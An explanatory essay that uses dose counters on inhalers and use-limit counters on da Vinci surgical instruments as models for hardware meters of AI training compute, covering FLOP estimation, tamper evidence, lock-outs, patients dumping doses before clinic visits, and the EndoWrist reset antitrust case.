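# Usage counters on regulated devices as a model for metering AI compute

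## What a usage counter does and what a compute threshold needs

A usage counter is a part of a device that records how much the device has been used. Examples include the odometer in a car and the dose counter on an inhaler, which shows the patient how many doses remain or warns when few are left. Buyers, inspectors and regulators in several industries rely on such counters, mostly because they cannot watch the device being used.

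The computation used to train AI models should be counted in the same way, because AI law now sets limits based on it. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a limit is called a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them.

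A counter inside the chips might replace the developer's own report of how much compute it used. Whether it could depends partly on engineering and partly on institutions, and older counters offer evidence mainly about the institutions. Writers on AI governance often use nuclear inspection as a model, but there seems to be no published proposal for AI chips that starts from dose counters, and lessons from medical devices may not apply to data centers.

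### Chips, operations and training

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. The usual kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which can do many calculations at once. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a more specialized chip for the same work. Both definitions follow the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) prepared for the US Congress.

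During training, accelerators repeatedly run examples through a model and adjust its parameters, the numerical values that determine its outputs. Inference is the use of the trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks. The same chips do both, with much the same arithmetic, so a count of operations alone does not distinguish training from inference.

The unit of that arithmetic is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and for very large or small values. FLOP/s is the rate per second. Accelerators usually multiply two numbers and add the result to a running sum in a single instruction. Epoch AI, a research organization that keeps a database of AI models, counts this as two FLOP in its methods page, *Estimation*, and chipmakers do the same in their specifications. Some software tools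 count it as one, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A regulator who compared a reading in one convention with a threshold in the other would be wrong by a factor of two, even if no one had cheated.

### How developers estimate training compute

Developers do not read training compute off an instrument. They work it out, usually by multiplication. The European Commission (2025), in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, gives the formula as

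C = N × L × H × U

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time for which they ran in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the utilization, meaning the average share of that peak which the chips actually reached. Utilization stays well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the result of an earlier calculation. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. Meta reported 38% to 43% for its Llama 3.1 model, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

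Nvidia's H100 GPU has a peak speed of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilization of 40%, one chip does about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would then take about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 29,000 chips for 100 days or one chip for about 8,000 years. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

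The daily figure above is consistent with a real case. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The cluster would have needed about 68 days at that daily rate, which is within the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for a leading model.

Some of the four factors are easier for an outsider to check than others. The chipmaker's data sheet lists the peak rate, and an inspector can count the chips. Running time and utilization are recorded in the developer's logs, and the total is proportional to each. If utilization was really 60% and the developer reported 20%, the declared total would be a third of the true one, even if the other three factors were reported correctly.

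The peak rate also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. For its newer Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10^15 with 8-bit numbers and 35 × 10^15 for training with 4-bit numbers. At 40% utilization and 16 bits, about 7,200 of these chips would finish the example run, which took 29,000 chips, in 100 days. The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally whatever its precision, so at equal utilization, an hour on one Rubin can count as almost nine times as much training compute with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. A meter that recorded only chip-hours, probably the easiest kind to build, would not capture this difference.

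Developers can also estimate training compute, C, from the model's design. For many language models, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model uses about two FLOP per parameter to process it, a multiplication and an addition, and training uses about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, this formula gives the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP already mentioned, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

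A regulator can compare the two estimates of the same number. Erben and colleagues report that they differ by at most about a factor of two, and would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. This check would expose a large misstatement, but it helps little when a model is close to the threshold. It also fails if a developer falsifies both sets of inputs consistently, since direct verification would need access to the hardware. Estimates made by outsiders without the developer's cooperation are far less accurate. For models such as GPT-4, where most of the inputs are guesses, Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 31 in either direction.

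A counter doesn't need to be very accurate, because the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer, in its best judgment, considers accurate to within 30%. Lack of independence is a bigger problem with the present figures than imprecision.

A counter would also measure something slightly different from what the law counts. *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026) distinguishes utilization based only on the model's useful operations from utilization based on every operation the chip executed, including redundant ones. Developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and compute them again later. The chip does this work twice, but the European Commission lets developers leave out the repetition, so an accurate counter could show a higher total than an honest declaration.

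*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count nearly everything they spend on a project and itemize it in a report that others can audit, because narrow rules encourage developers to manipulate what they count. Its example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost under $6 million to develop. That figure excluded the training of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which DeepSeek-V3 learned. Such a figure can be accurate for what it includes and still leave out relevant work. A counter can establish how many operations a chip performed, but somebody must still decide which of them belong to which model.

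### The parts of a meter

Whatever it counts, a meter that a stranger can trust has five parts:

- a sensor, which registers each unit of use as it happens
- a stored total, which survives a loss of power
- protection of that total against anyone who would like to change it
- a link between the total and the identity of the particular device
- a way to report the total to the person who relies on it

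Strength in one part of a usage counter does not make up for weakness in another. An exact sensor is of little use if the owner can roll back the total, and protecting the total doesn't help much if nobody can tell which device it came from.

The sensor is probably the easiest part to provide on an accelerator. The H100 already contains counters for its operations, although Ansari points out that they exist for debugging and lack serious protection. The link to identity is also already in commercial use. Nvidia fuses cryptographic keys into each H100 at manufacture, and the chip can use them for attestation, a signed statement about its identity and state that another computer can verify. No one has built all five parts together to a standard that would satisfy a suspicious regulator.

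Checking a compute threshold also requires adding up readings from many chips, whereas a car's odometer can be read alone. After 100 days, each of the 29,000 chips in the example would show about 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, which is 1/29,000 of the run's total and far below the threshold. The sum is correct only if it counts every chip that took part exactly once and excludes any other work those chips did. A missing chip lowers the total just as a falsely low reading does, so linking each reading to a specific chip matters far more in a data center than linking an odometer to a specific car.

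### Tampering and lock-outs

A device can protect its total by being tamper-resistant, which means it is hard to interfere with, or tamper-evident, which means interference leaves a sign that an inspector can find, such as a broken seal. A tamper-evident device may still be quite easy to interfere with. According to the reference entry on the subject from EPFL, the Swiss technical university, no single solution is tamper-proof, and protection often takes several layers.

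How much of each a counter needs depends on the opponent. Ansari distinguishes companies that want to avoid costs or reporting, well-funded groups outside government, and states with their own semiconductor laboratories. Against companies and private groups, resistance only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. No chip is sure to withstand a state laboratory, but attacking chips individually does not scale to thousands of them. Ansari therefore recommends a standard of tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The argument is weaker against a state that compromises a whole production run before the chips leave the factory, which Ansari considers the more serious danger.

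Tamper evidence has running costs that tamper resistance does not. Someone has to inspect the counter reasonably often, and there has to be a penalty when they find a broken seal. Without inspections, a tamper-evident counter gives about as much assurance as an unprotected one.

Counters also differ in what happens at the limit. The ordinary dose counter, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends for inhalers, only displays the count, and the patient decides what to do when it reaches zero. A lock-out stops the device at the limit, as in some surgical robot instruments. It enforces the limit without anyone present, but it makes every error more serious, because a reading that is too high disables a working machine. It also gives the owner a motive to tamper with the counter, which a display alone would not.

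Under the European threshold, a developer who passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks, among other duties, but may continue training. A counter that reports usage without locking the chip would be enough for this rule. Several proposals for AI chips go further and would have the chip slow down or stop once an allowance runs out.

### Questions for each device

How good a counter has to be depends heavily on the people around it. The holder is the party that has the device in its possession: a patient, a hospital, a driver, a state, the operator of a data center. The verifier is the party that relies on the count without holding the device, such as a buyer, an inspector, a regulator or a treaty partner. The same questions apply to inhalers, surgical instruments, cars, trucks and nuclear facilities, and then to accelerators:

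- Who holds the device?
- Who relies on the count?
- Who gains from a false count, and in which direction?
- What does the count trigger?
- What independent check exists?

With an inhaler, the patient both holds the device and relies on the count, and has no reason to deceive himself. With accelerators, the holder is the developer or a cloud company that rents it chips, while the party relying on the count is a regulator who may be in another country. The developer also gains from an undercount. Erben and colleagues worry that developers who want to escape their duties may understate a training run or not declare it at all. A counter helps with understatement but does nothing about chips the regulator doesn't know exist.

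Which errors a designer should tolerate depends on whether users are more likely to understate or overstate their usage. If the danger is an undercount, the meter should count high in doubtful cases. Erben and colleagues take this approach to chips that handle two number formats at once, where the logs cannot show how much work went into each. They would apply the peak rate of the smaller format, which is the higher of the two, and accept a possible overcount.

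Rough independent checks on accelerators do exist. A regulator could use cloud companies' billing records to estimate an upper limit on a customer's training compute, though these records are much less useful when the cloud company and the developer belong to the same firm. Electricity use can also be monitored. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured a GPU's supply current from outside the chip and fitted a statistical model to its pattern during permitted work. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training. However, the method doesn't count operations, and it depends on an honest reference recording of the permitted work. If that recording is corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training.

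## Dose counters on inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurized canister in a plastic holder with a mouthpiece. When the user presses the canister down, a valve releases one measured spray of medicine. People use them mainly for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways often caused by smoking. Some inhalers are used daily to control the disease, while rescue inhalers open the airways quickly during an attack.

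Manufacturers fill the canister with more than the labeled number of sprays, because otherwise the last labeled sprays might contain less medicine than the earlier ones. According to the FDA's 2003 guidance for manufacturers, *Integration of Dose-Counting Mechanisms into MDI Drug Products*, an inhaler labeled for 120 sprays may therefore give another 20 to 30. The dose in these extra sprays is often unreliable, and with continued use it shrinks to almost nothing. The inhaler still sprays because propellant and other inactive ingredients can make up more than 95% of the contents, and the user cannot tell the difference. Someone who takes two sprays twice a day would finish the 120 labeled sprays in 30 days and could then inhale doses of unknown strength for another five to seven days.

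Without a counter, patients can reliably work out how many doses are left only by writing down every spray and subtracting. Shaking the canister is a poor test, and floating it in water, another common test, can damage it. Patients who guess will either throw away good medicine or keep using an inhaler that no longer works, which the FDA calls potentially dangerous.

*Historical cohort study examining comparative effectiveness of albuterol inhalers* (Price, Rigazio et al., 2016) cites research in which only 8% of patients counted their sprays and replaced the inhaler on time. In a survey of 224 patients that it also cites, 72% shook the inhaler to judge how much medicine was left, and 42% waited until they thought the inhaler had stopped working. Among 1,095 adults who went to an emergency department for asthma, 30% had run out of an inhaled medicine in the week before.

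### The FDA's advice to manufacturers

The FDA recommended that manufacturers build a dose counter into every new metered-dose inhaler for the lungs. The counter can show a number or a color that changes when few doses remain. Removable add-ons don't qualify, because a patient could move them between products. Building the counter in is a simple mechanical way to link a total to a particular device.

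A numeric counter should count down from the labeled number of sprays to zero, so that the patient doesn't have to remember the starting number. It should also give a warning while there is still time to get a replacement. According to the label text in Guideline Central's *ProAir Digihaler*, the numbers on that inhaler turn red at 20, as a reminder to arrange a refill, and the whole background turns red at 0.

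The FDA asked for counters as close to 100% reliable as possible. If some errors are unavoidable, the design should specifically avoid undercounts, in which the inhaler sprays but the counter does not advance. Since the display counts down, an undercount leaves it showing too many doses, and the patient may rely on medicine that isn't there. An overcount wastes some medicine, because the patient discards the inhaler a little early, but it is much less dangerous. Erben and colleagues reasoned similarly when they preferred an overcount for chips whose logs are ambiguous.

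Manufacturers are supposed to show that a counter is reliable in the laboratory, under simulated use and "potential abuse", and then among patients, including children and older people. They don't have to prove that it improves anyone's health. A company that has tested a counter with patients on one inhaler would not ordinarily need to repeat those studies when it puts the same counter on another, but it should repeat the laboratory tests, because inhalers release doses differently.

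The FDA treats a lock-out as optional and advises against it on rescue inhalers. During an attack, even a partial dose beyond the labeled number could save a life. *Clinical Impact of a Digital Dose Counter Pressurized Metered-Dose Inhaler* raises a similar doubt about lock-outs on inhalers that patients use both daily and for rescue. Whether a lock-out is acceptable therefore depends on what the user loses when the device stops, however accurate the counter is. Makers of some surgical robot instruments chose to include a lock-out.

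The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the pharmaceutical quality of inhalation and nasal medicinal products* (2025) gives manufacturers a modest reason to include a lock-out where it is safe. Manufacturers normally have to test how the dose declines after the last labeled spray, but they may skip that test if the inhaler cannot spray beyond the labeled number. They should, however, consider whether the lock-out still works after ordinary handling, such as carrying or dropping the inhaler.

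### How counters became normal

The FDA's guidance is not binding, and it uses "should" to mean suggested or recommended, not required. The FDA also said it would consider other accurate ways of telling patients how much medicine was left. The guidance covered inhalers under development. For inhalers already on sale, the FDA only encouraged counters, because redesigning them could be expensive. The expense was especially hard to justify for inhalers that used chlorofluorocarbons as propellants, since the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, was going to remove them from the market.

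Some publications overstated the FDA's guidance. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Dose-by-dose does it for 3M* (2007) reported that the FDA had made counters mandatory on new metered-dose inhalers. *Clinical Impact of a Digital Dose Counter Pressurized Metered-Dose Inhaler* states that the FDA recommended lock-outs, but the guidance leaves that choice to the manufacturer.

The FDA's later decisions were consistent with its 2003 guidance. In 2004, it approved ProAir HFA, an albuterol rescue inhaler, without a counter. The manufacturer, Teva, obtained approval for a version with a counter in March 2012 and began selling it in January 2013 (OINDPnews, *Teva Pro-Air MDI with dose counter now available in US*, 2013), nearly ten years after the guidance. Teva had waited until it had enough stock to replace the old version completely.

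Teva then asked the FDA to hold its competitors to the same standard. In one petition, it asked the agency to refuse any application based on ProAir HFA unless the product had a counter. In a second, it extended the request to all rescue inhalers, brand-name or generic, and asked for a plan to convert those already on the market. Teva cited patient safety, but it also had a commercial interest, since it had already paid for the change.

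The FDA answered in December 2013 and April 2014 and granted part of what Teva wanted. According to the consultancy Lachman Consultants, the agency declined to require a counter on every new metered-dose inhaler and said it would decide case by case. But a generic must have a counter if the brand-name inhaler has one, even if the brand adds it while the generic's application is under review. Perrigo applied in November 2011 to sell a generic albuterol inhaler and had already amended its application in July 2013 to include a counter.

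This rule let counters spread without a general mandate, because each brand that adopted a counter raised the requirement for its future copies. In 2014 the FDA approved a counter for another Teva inhaler, QVAR, and Teva said all its US respiratory brands would soon have one (OINDPnews, *FDA approves QVAR HFA with dose counter*). Older products changed slowly. *Dose Counters & Indicators*, a 2017 industry article in ONdrugDelivery, still described most metered-dose inhalers on the market as offering no practical way to know how many doses were left.

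European guidance became stricter over the same period. The EMA (2006) wanted a counter or other fill indicator on dry powder inhalers that measure out each dose from a store of powder, and only encouraged counters on other multidose inhalers. Under its 2025 guideline, in effect since February 1, 2026, all new multidose inhalers should have a counter, or the manufacturer must describe another way to work out what is left. The EMA now describes the number of doses used or remaining as "key information for the patient".

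The European change came more than 24 years after the FDA's *Draft Guidance for Industry on Integration of Dose-Counting Mechanisms* (2001). Even this slow spread depended on regulators with the power to approve each product before it goes on sale. An AI chip regulator without that power would probably need a binding rule, or a large customer that insisted on usage counters.

### How a mechanical counter works

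Most of these counters are purely mechanical. Pressing the canister down opens the valve and advances a small numbered wheel or ring by one step. Engineers call such a counter displacement-driven because it responds to how far the canister moves.

Errors arise because the valve and the counter do not act at exactly the same point. Suppose the valve opens after the canister moves a distance *v*, and the counter advances after it moves a distance *c*. If *c* is greater than *v*, an incomplete press can release a spray without advancing the counter, causing an undercount. If *c* is smaller than *v*, an incomplete press can cause an overcount by advancing the counter without releasing a spray. Parts vary slightly between inhalers, so a manufacturer cannot make the two distances identical in every unit. To follow the FDA's advice, it would set *c* slightly below *v* and accept a few overcounts.

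3M addressed this problem with a dose counter that reached the market through FDA approval in 2010. *Integrated Dose by Dose Counter Receives FDA Approval* (Pharmaceutical Processing World, 2010) reports that the counter is designed to match the valve's movement as closely as possible, to prevent undercounts and minimize overcounts from misuse.

The counter records movements of the canister, whether or not anyone inhales, so a spray into the air counts the same as one that reaches the lungs. This suits a patient who only wants to know how much medicine is left, because both sprays use it up.

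### Accuracy in use

The lowest error rate comes from an inhaler for daily treatment with mometasone and formoterol. For four weeks, patients with asthma or COPD wrote down each spray and each counter reading. The main analysis covered the 233 who used at least 90% of the labeled sprays. They recorded 33 mismatches between sprays and counter readings in 26,317 sprays, or about one in 800, and the counter undercounted in 13 of them. The error rate was about ten times as high with a strip for counting by hand.

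The counter on a dry-powder albuterol inhaler was less accurate, though still accurate enough for practical purposes. In a trial that enrolled 317 patients for up to 50 days, the counter failed to advance about twice in every 200 inhalations. After 200 inhalations, the reading was off by about two on average.

Both trials relied on diaries, so some of the apparent counter errors may be patients' mistakes. The trials also admitted only patients who had already followed their instructions at least 90% of the time, and people who handle an inhaler carelessly might see more errors.

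*A Study to Determine the Reliability of a Top Mount Actuation Indicator*, carried out at 26 American clinics in 2005 and 2006, reported a worse result. The counter sat on top of a canister of levalbuterol, another rescue drug, which 174 patients used as needed for up to nine weeks. Researchers compared the counter's reading with the number of sprays they estimated from the canister's weight loss. The two agreed to within five sprays only 34.5% of the time. Most of the errors were overcounts, which are safer than undercounts. Errors in the weight-based estimates may explain part of the disagreement, but a counter that is off this often is of limited use.

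Most patients described this inhaler as easy or very easy to use, and only three found the canister hard to push down. Their satisfaction is weak evidence that the counter is accurate, because a patient has no second count to compare with the display.

Reznik and Ozuah (2012), in *Measurement of Inhaled Corticosteroid Adherence in Inner-City, Minority Children with Persistent Asthma*, checked the dose counters on inhalers that had been in use. Each counter was part of the canister, and nobody could reset it. The researchers collected the inhalers from the children's homes, tested a random 10%, and found none that sprayed without advancing the counter. An inspector might make the same kind of spot check, which takes little work because it requires only a sample.

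A well-made mechanical counter can thus keep its error to about 1% or less when ordinary patients use it, well below the 30% that the European Commission allows for estimates of training compute. The levalbuterol result shows that a manufacturer cannot assume this accuracy without testing the device in use.

### Whether counters improve health

The evidence that counters help patients is weaker than the evidence that they count doses accurately. Price and colleagues used American insurance claims to compare 67,251 patients whose albuterol inhaler had a counter with 26,729 whose inhaler had none. In the year after the first prescription, the statistically adjusted rate of emergency department visits for breathing problems was 45% lower in the group with counters.

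However, the study was not randomized, and the groups used different brands. Patients with a counter had Ventolin, made by GlaxoSmithKline, and the others had ProAir or Proventil. The groups already differed in the year before that first prescription, when 0.6% of the counter group and 1.5% of the other group had made such an emergency visit. In the year after it, the figures were 0.5% and 1.1%, so the unadjusted relative gap was slightly wider before the prescription than after it.

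Price and colleagues adjusted for earlier visits and several other differences, but whatever made the groups so unequal at the start may have kept affecting them in ways the insurance data do not capture. Both groups had severe attacks and used rescue medicine at about the same rate. The researchers suggest that counters help by ensuring that patients have a working inhaler when an attack comes, not by preventing attacks. This explanation is plausible and fits the survey evidence on empty inhalers, but the comparison cannot establish it. Two of the four authors worked for Teva, which was selling ProAir with a counter by the time the paper appeared.

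### Emptying inhalers before a clinic visit

When a doctor or researcher uses the count to judge whether a patient has followed instructions, the patient has something to gain from a high count and still holds the device.

Clinical trials depend on judging whether participants take the medicine, because a useful drug can look useless if they do not. The Lung Health Study, a five-year American trial, tested whether intensive help to stop smoking and regular use of an inhaled bronchodilator, a drug that widens the airways, would slow COPD. Rand and colleagues (1995), in *Long-term metered-dose inhaler adherence in a clinical trial*, followed 3,923 of its participants for two years and measured their inhaler use by self-report and by weighing the canisters. A canister gets lighter with each spray, so its weight serves as a crude usage counter.

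The researchers also attached an electronic monitor, the Nebulizer Chronolog, to some participants' inhalers to record the date and time of every spray. *Unpredictability of deception in compliance with physician-prescribed bronchodilator inhaler use* (Simmons et al., 2000) examined the first year of records from 101 smokers aged 35 to 60 who did not know what the device was for. Thirty of them "dumped" medication at least once, which the paper defined as using more than 100 sprays within three hours. Most of these episodes came shortly before a clinic visit, which suggests that the participants were trying to hide missed doses from the staff.

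The prescribed dose was two sprays three times a day, or six sprays a day, so a hundred sprays is about 17 days' worth of medicine. A participant could skip more than two weeks of doses, empty the inhaler in an afternoon and hand in a canister with about the expected weight.

Participants who dumped doses reported about the same use as the others, and their canisters weighed about the same, but the time-stamped records showed significantly lower compliance among them. Canister weights and counter readings measure only total use, so they can't distinguish six sprays a day for 17 days from about a hundred sprays in an afternoon.

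The sprays were real, and the canister's weight correctly reflected their total. The mistake was to infer from the total that somebody had inhaled the medicine on schedule. A seal or a stronger casing would not have prevented that mistake, because the participants had not opened or altered the inhalers.

The clinics also could not have predicted which participants were likely to dump, so they could not have targeted their checks. Simmons and colleagues compared the two groups on measures including demographics, smoking, lung function, symptoms, medical history and assigned treatment, and found nothing that predicted dumping.

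Of another 135 participants, who had been told that the monitor recorded their use, only one dumped doses. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a fall from 30% to under 1% is too large to be chance. People who knew that the device recorded the time had a reason not to dump doses, because a hundred sprays in an afternoon would look suspicious.

Knowing about the monitor did less to make people take their medicine. Nides, Tashkin and colleagues (1993), in *Improving inhaler adherence in a clinical trial*, enrolled 251 participants at two centers of the Lung Health Study and showed some of them detailed records of their own use. After four months, these participants averaged 1.95 of the three prescribed sessions a day, compared with 1.65 in the group without feedback. They took the correct two sprays in 80% of sessions, compared with 60.3%. Even with feedback, participants missed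 about a third of their sessions. According to a reader's notes on the study in the Occupational Asthma Reference database, dumping stopped in the feedback group. A record that people cannot easily game may therefore show poor compliance accurately without doing much to improve it.

Later research found similar behavior with other drugs. *The Effect of Connected "Smart" Inhalers on Medication Adherence* reviews a trial by Charles and colleagues in which 110 participants used an inhaled steroid meant for daily prevention. On 53 occasions, a participant took at least ten sprays in one day, and a quarter of those occasions fell on the day of a clinic visit. Some of these participants may have taken extra medicine because they felt unwell, not to deceive anyone. The review *Aerosol Therapy in Asthma* puts the share of asthma patients who dump doses at 18% to 30%.

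Researchers can also remove the motive to run the counter down by not telling people that it will be read. Reznik and Ozuah did not tell parents why they were collecting the inhalers, so the parents had no particular reason to run the counter down first. They also marked each child's inhaler and asked whether anyone else had used it or whether the child had used another one. Without those questions, even an accurate count could have included doses taken by a brother or sister.

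### What time stamps add and what they cost

A dose total can overstate how closely a patient follows a prescription, even when nobody is trying to deceive. *The Effect of Connected "Smart" Inhalers on Medication Adherence* (Moran et al.) reports that among 184 people with COPD, the number of doses used was 59% of the number prescribed, but patients attempted only 47% within the scheduled time.

The gap can be much larger if the monitor also checks how people inhale. *Digital remote maintenance inhaler adherence interventions in COPD* describes a study in which Hesso and colleagues attached a small sound recorder to the dry powder inhalers of 29 patients for a month. According to the dose counters, the median patient had taken 100% of the prescribed doses. According to the recordings, the median for doses attempted at the correct intervals was 78.8%, and it fell to 47.4% when the researchers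 excluded doses with mistakes in technique. These percentages are rough because the study had only 29 patients, but the counters clearly missed errors in both timing and technique.

A developer would be tempted to understate an accelerator's count, so running extra operations would not help. But a total still does not show whether a chip's operations went into one large training run or many small jobs. Recording when the operations ran would help to tell these apart, since thousands of chips working on one model tend to be busy together for weeks.

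More detailed records can go wrong in more ways. *Self-Management Maintenance Inhalation Therapy With eHealth (SELFIE)* compared an electronic monitor's records with what 32 patients reported by telephone. Of 932 entries, 85.4% matched, 11.1% were doses the monitor missed, and 3.5% were doses it recorded but the patient had not taken. The records fully matched the patients' reports for only 6 of the 32 devices. Two patients took more medicine than prescribed because the data reached their phones late and they thought they had forgotten a dose.

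The older monitors were also unreliable. In the study by Nides and colleagues, 27 of 237 monitors, or about one in nine, failed because of battery or technical faults. When a monitor fails, a researcher has to decide whether the gap in the record is accidental or deliberate. A regulator would face the same question if a compute meter in a data center stopped reporting.

A mechanical counter and an electronic monitor can make up for each other's faults. In *A Method to Assess Adherence in Inhaler Use*, 69 patients used inhalers that had both a dose counter and a sound recorder. The counters registered 8,416 doses, and the recordings contained 7,391 inhalations. The recordings came only from devices that had worked for the full month, so uninhaled doses do not explain the whole difference of about 12%. The two measures were still closely correlated across patients, with an R² of 0.95, where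 1 would be a perfect match. If they diverge for one patient, the doctor knows to examine that patient's inhaler.

Some commercial inhalers now combine a display with electronic records. According to Guideline Central, the ProAir Digihaler has an ordinary display for the patient and an electronic module that stores each use and the strength of the breath. The module can send these records to a phone app, but the inhaler delivers its medicine even if the patient doesn't use the app.

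## Use limits on surgical robot instruments

The da Vinci is a robot for operating through small incisions. The surgeon moves hand controls at a console, and robot arms beside the operating table reproduce the movements with instruments inside the patient. The manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, also makes these instruments, which it calls EndoWrists. They include forceps, scalpels and scissors that bend like a human wrist. Hospitals can sterilize and reuse an EndoWrist, but each one contains a usage counter that locks it out after a set number of uses.

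The lock-out led to years of litigation over who may reset the counter. Judge Koh (2026) set out the facts in *Surgical Instrument Service Company, Inc. v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, an opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which is one level below the Supreme Court.

### What the counter counts

Intuitive sets each counter to a number of "lives", typically ten. The counter subtracts one life every time the hospital activates the instrument, no matter how long or hard the surgeon uses it, or for what purpose. When the counter reaches zero, the instrument stops working.

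The two sides in the lawsuit disagreed about the limit, but neither appears to have questioned whether the counter counts activations correctly. Wear presumably depends on how an instrument is used, yet a few minutes of light work and several hours of cutting each count as one use. This keeps the counter simple, but a hospital whose instrument stops after ten easy operations has good reason to think it could do more.

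Chip-hours are a similarly poor measure of computation because they ignore the precision of the arithmetic. A developer could explain this to the regulator if a meter only reported its total, but if the meter also stopped the chips, they would stop before the developer could explain.

### Safety and revenue

Intuitive says it limits the number of uses because of engineering constraints and patient safety. This is plausible, since an instrument that failed during an operation could injure the patient, and a fixed limit means that hospital staff don't have to judge wear themselves.

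The use limits also have a commercial explanation. Koh cites one of Intuitive's founding business plans, in which the company envisioned "a business model based on recurring revenue". Intuitive would earn less from selling robots than from selling "high margin" instruments that hospitals could reuse only as often as the company allowed.

Intuitive's revenue now largely matches the plan. In the second quarter of 2026, recurring revenue was 85% of the company's $2.89 billion total, according to Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026) of its earnings call. Instruments and accessories brought in $1.73 billion, about 60% of the total.

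Both explanations can be true, and both fit how Intuitive chose the number. Its marketing department set the target number of uses, and the company then tested the instruments for safety only up to that target. Such tests can show that ten uses are safe but not that an eleventh is dangerous. A regulator who reviewed the tests would have no reason to object, because the instrument did what the manufacturer claimed. Nobody had to find the highest safe number, and Intuitive had little incentive to look for it, since it sells more instruments when each one runs out sooner.

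A chipmaker that sold computing allowances along with its chips would have a similar conflict of interest. It could set the allowance low for commercial reasons and defend it as a safety measure. Public authorities choose compute thresholds, which reduces this problem only if the same authorities also set the counter's limit.

### The reset service

Surgical Instrument Service Company (SIS) is a family-run business that repairs surgical instruments for hospitals. In the spring of 2019 it learned that another company, Rebotix, could reset the EndoWrist's counter. The two companies agreed that SIS would find the hospitals and inspect, clean and refurbish the instruments, while Rebotix would reset the counters.

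SIS charged 40% less to reset an EndoWrist than the price of a new one. If a reset provided ten more uses, a hospital would pay 1.6 times the price of one instrument for twenty uses, instead of twice the price, and save 20%.

Rebotix had tested a representative sample of EndoWrists through 29 uses, nearly three times the usual limit, and found no decline in performance or condition. It also tested a smaller sample past 50 uses and found no significant deterioration. SIS serviced instruments for about six hospitals over about six months, starting in June 2019. Koh reports that the instruments performed as expected, with no evidence of harm to patients.

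These results give reason to doubt that ten uses is a physical limit, but they don't settle whether the service was safe. Rebotix had as much to gain from a favorable result as Intuitive had from a low limit. Six hospitals over six months is also too small a sample to rule out rare failures.

The lock-out created the market for resets. Hospitals would have had much less reason to pay for them if the counter had only displayed the number of uses. Unlike a patient whose rescue inhaler locks during an attack, a hospital loses mainly money when an instrument locks, but it loses that money again with every instrument.

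The EndoWrist gives some reason for caution about Ansari's argument that attacks on individual chips do not scale to thousands of them. One specialist company worked out how to reset the counter and could offer the service to all hospitals, so they did not need to know how to do it themselves. Attacking thousands of chips would still take such a company a great deal of work, but the designer of a lock-out should expect to face professionals who can spread their costs over many customers.

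### Enforcement by contract

Rebotix had overcome the lock-out, but Intuitive had also written the limit into its contracts. Its sales agreement barred hospitals from using the da Vinci with any instrument that Intuitive had not made or approved. A second agreement prohibited unapproved repairs and gave hospitals only a limited license to each EndoWrist. The license expired after the maximum number of uses.

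When Intuitive discovered the service, it warned the hospitals by letter that using EndoWrists beyond the programmed number of uses was a material breach of contract, and that Intuitive might stop accepting service calls for the robots themselves. Every one of SIS's customers then stopped using the service.

The letters worked because the hospitals depended on Intuitive. American hospitals had more than 5,000 da Vinci robots and only a few dozen from Intuitive's competitors. Some cancer operations cannot be done by conventional keyhole surgery, and hospitals needed to offer robotic surgery to recruit surgeons. A hospital that lost support for its da Vinci would have lost far more than it saved on forceps.

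Contracts could probably enforce a use limit on accelerators in the same way, as long as the holder is a known customer who needs the chipmaker's repairs and software. They would do little against a state that expects no further support or a company that got its chips from smugglers.

### What the court decided

SIS sued Intuitive in May 2021 under US antitrust law, mainly accusing it of tying, which means using power over one product to make customers buy another. SIS alleged that Intuitive used its control of the surgical robot market to force hospitals to buy new EndoWrists.

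The case went to trial in January 2025 but never reached a verdict. After three weeks, the judge decided to tell the jury that SIS had to prove several more points, including that hospitals did not generally know about the restrictions when they bought the robot and could not accurately predict its lifetime cost. SIS had presented no evidence on these points, so it accepted judgment for Intuitive and appealed. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law, supported the appeal (Law360, *Robo-Surgery Co., FTC Urge 9th Circ. To Revive Antitrust Case*).

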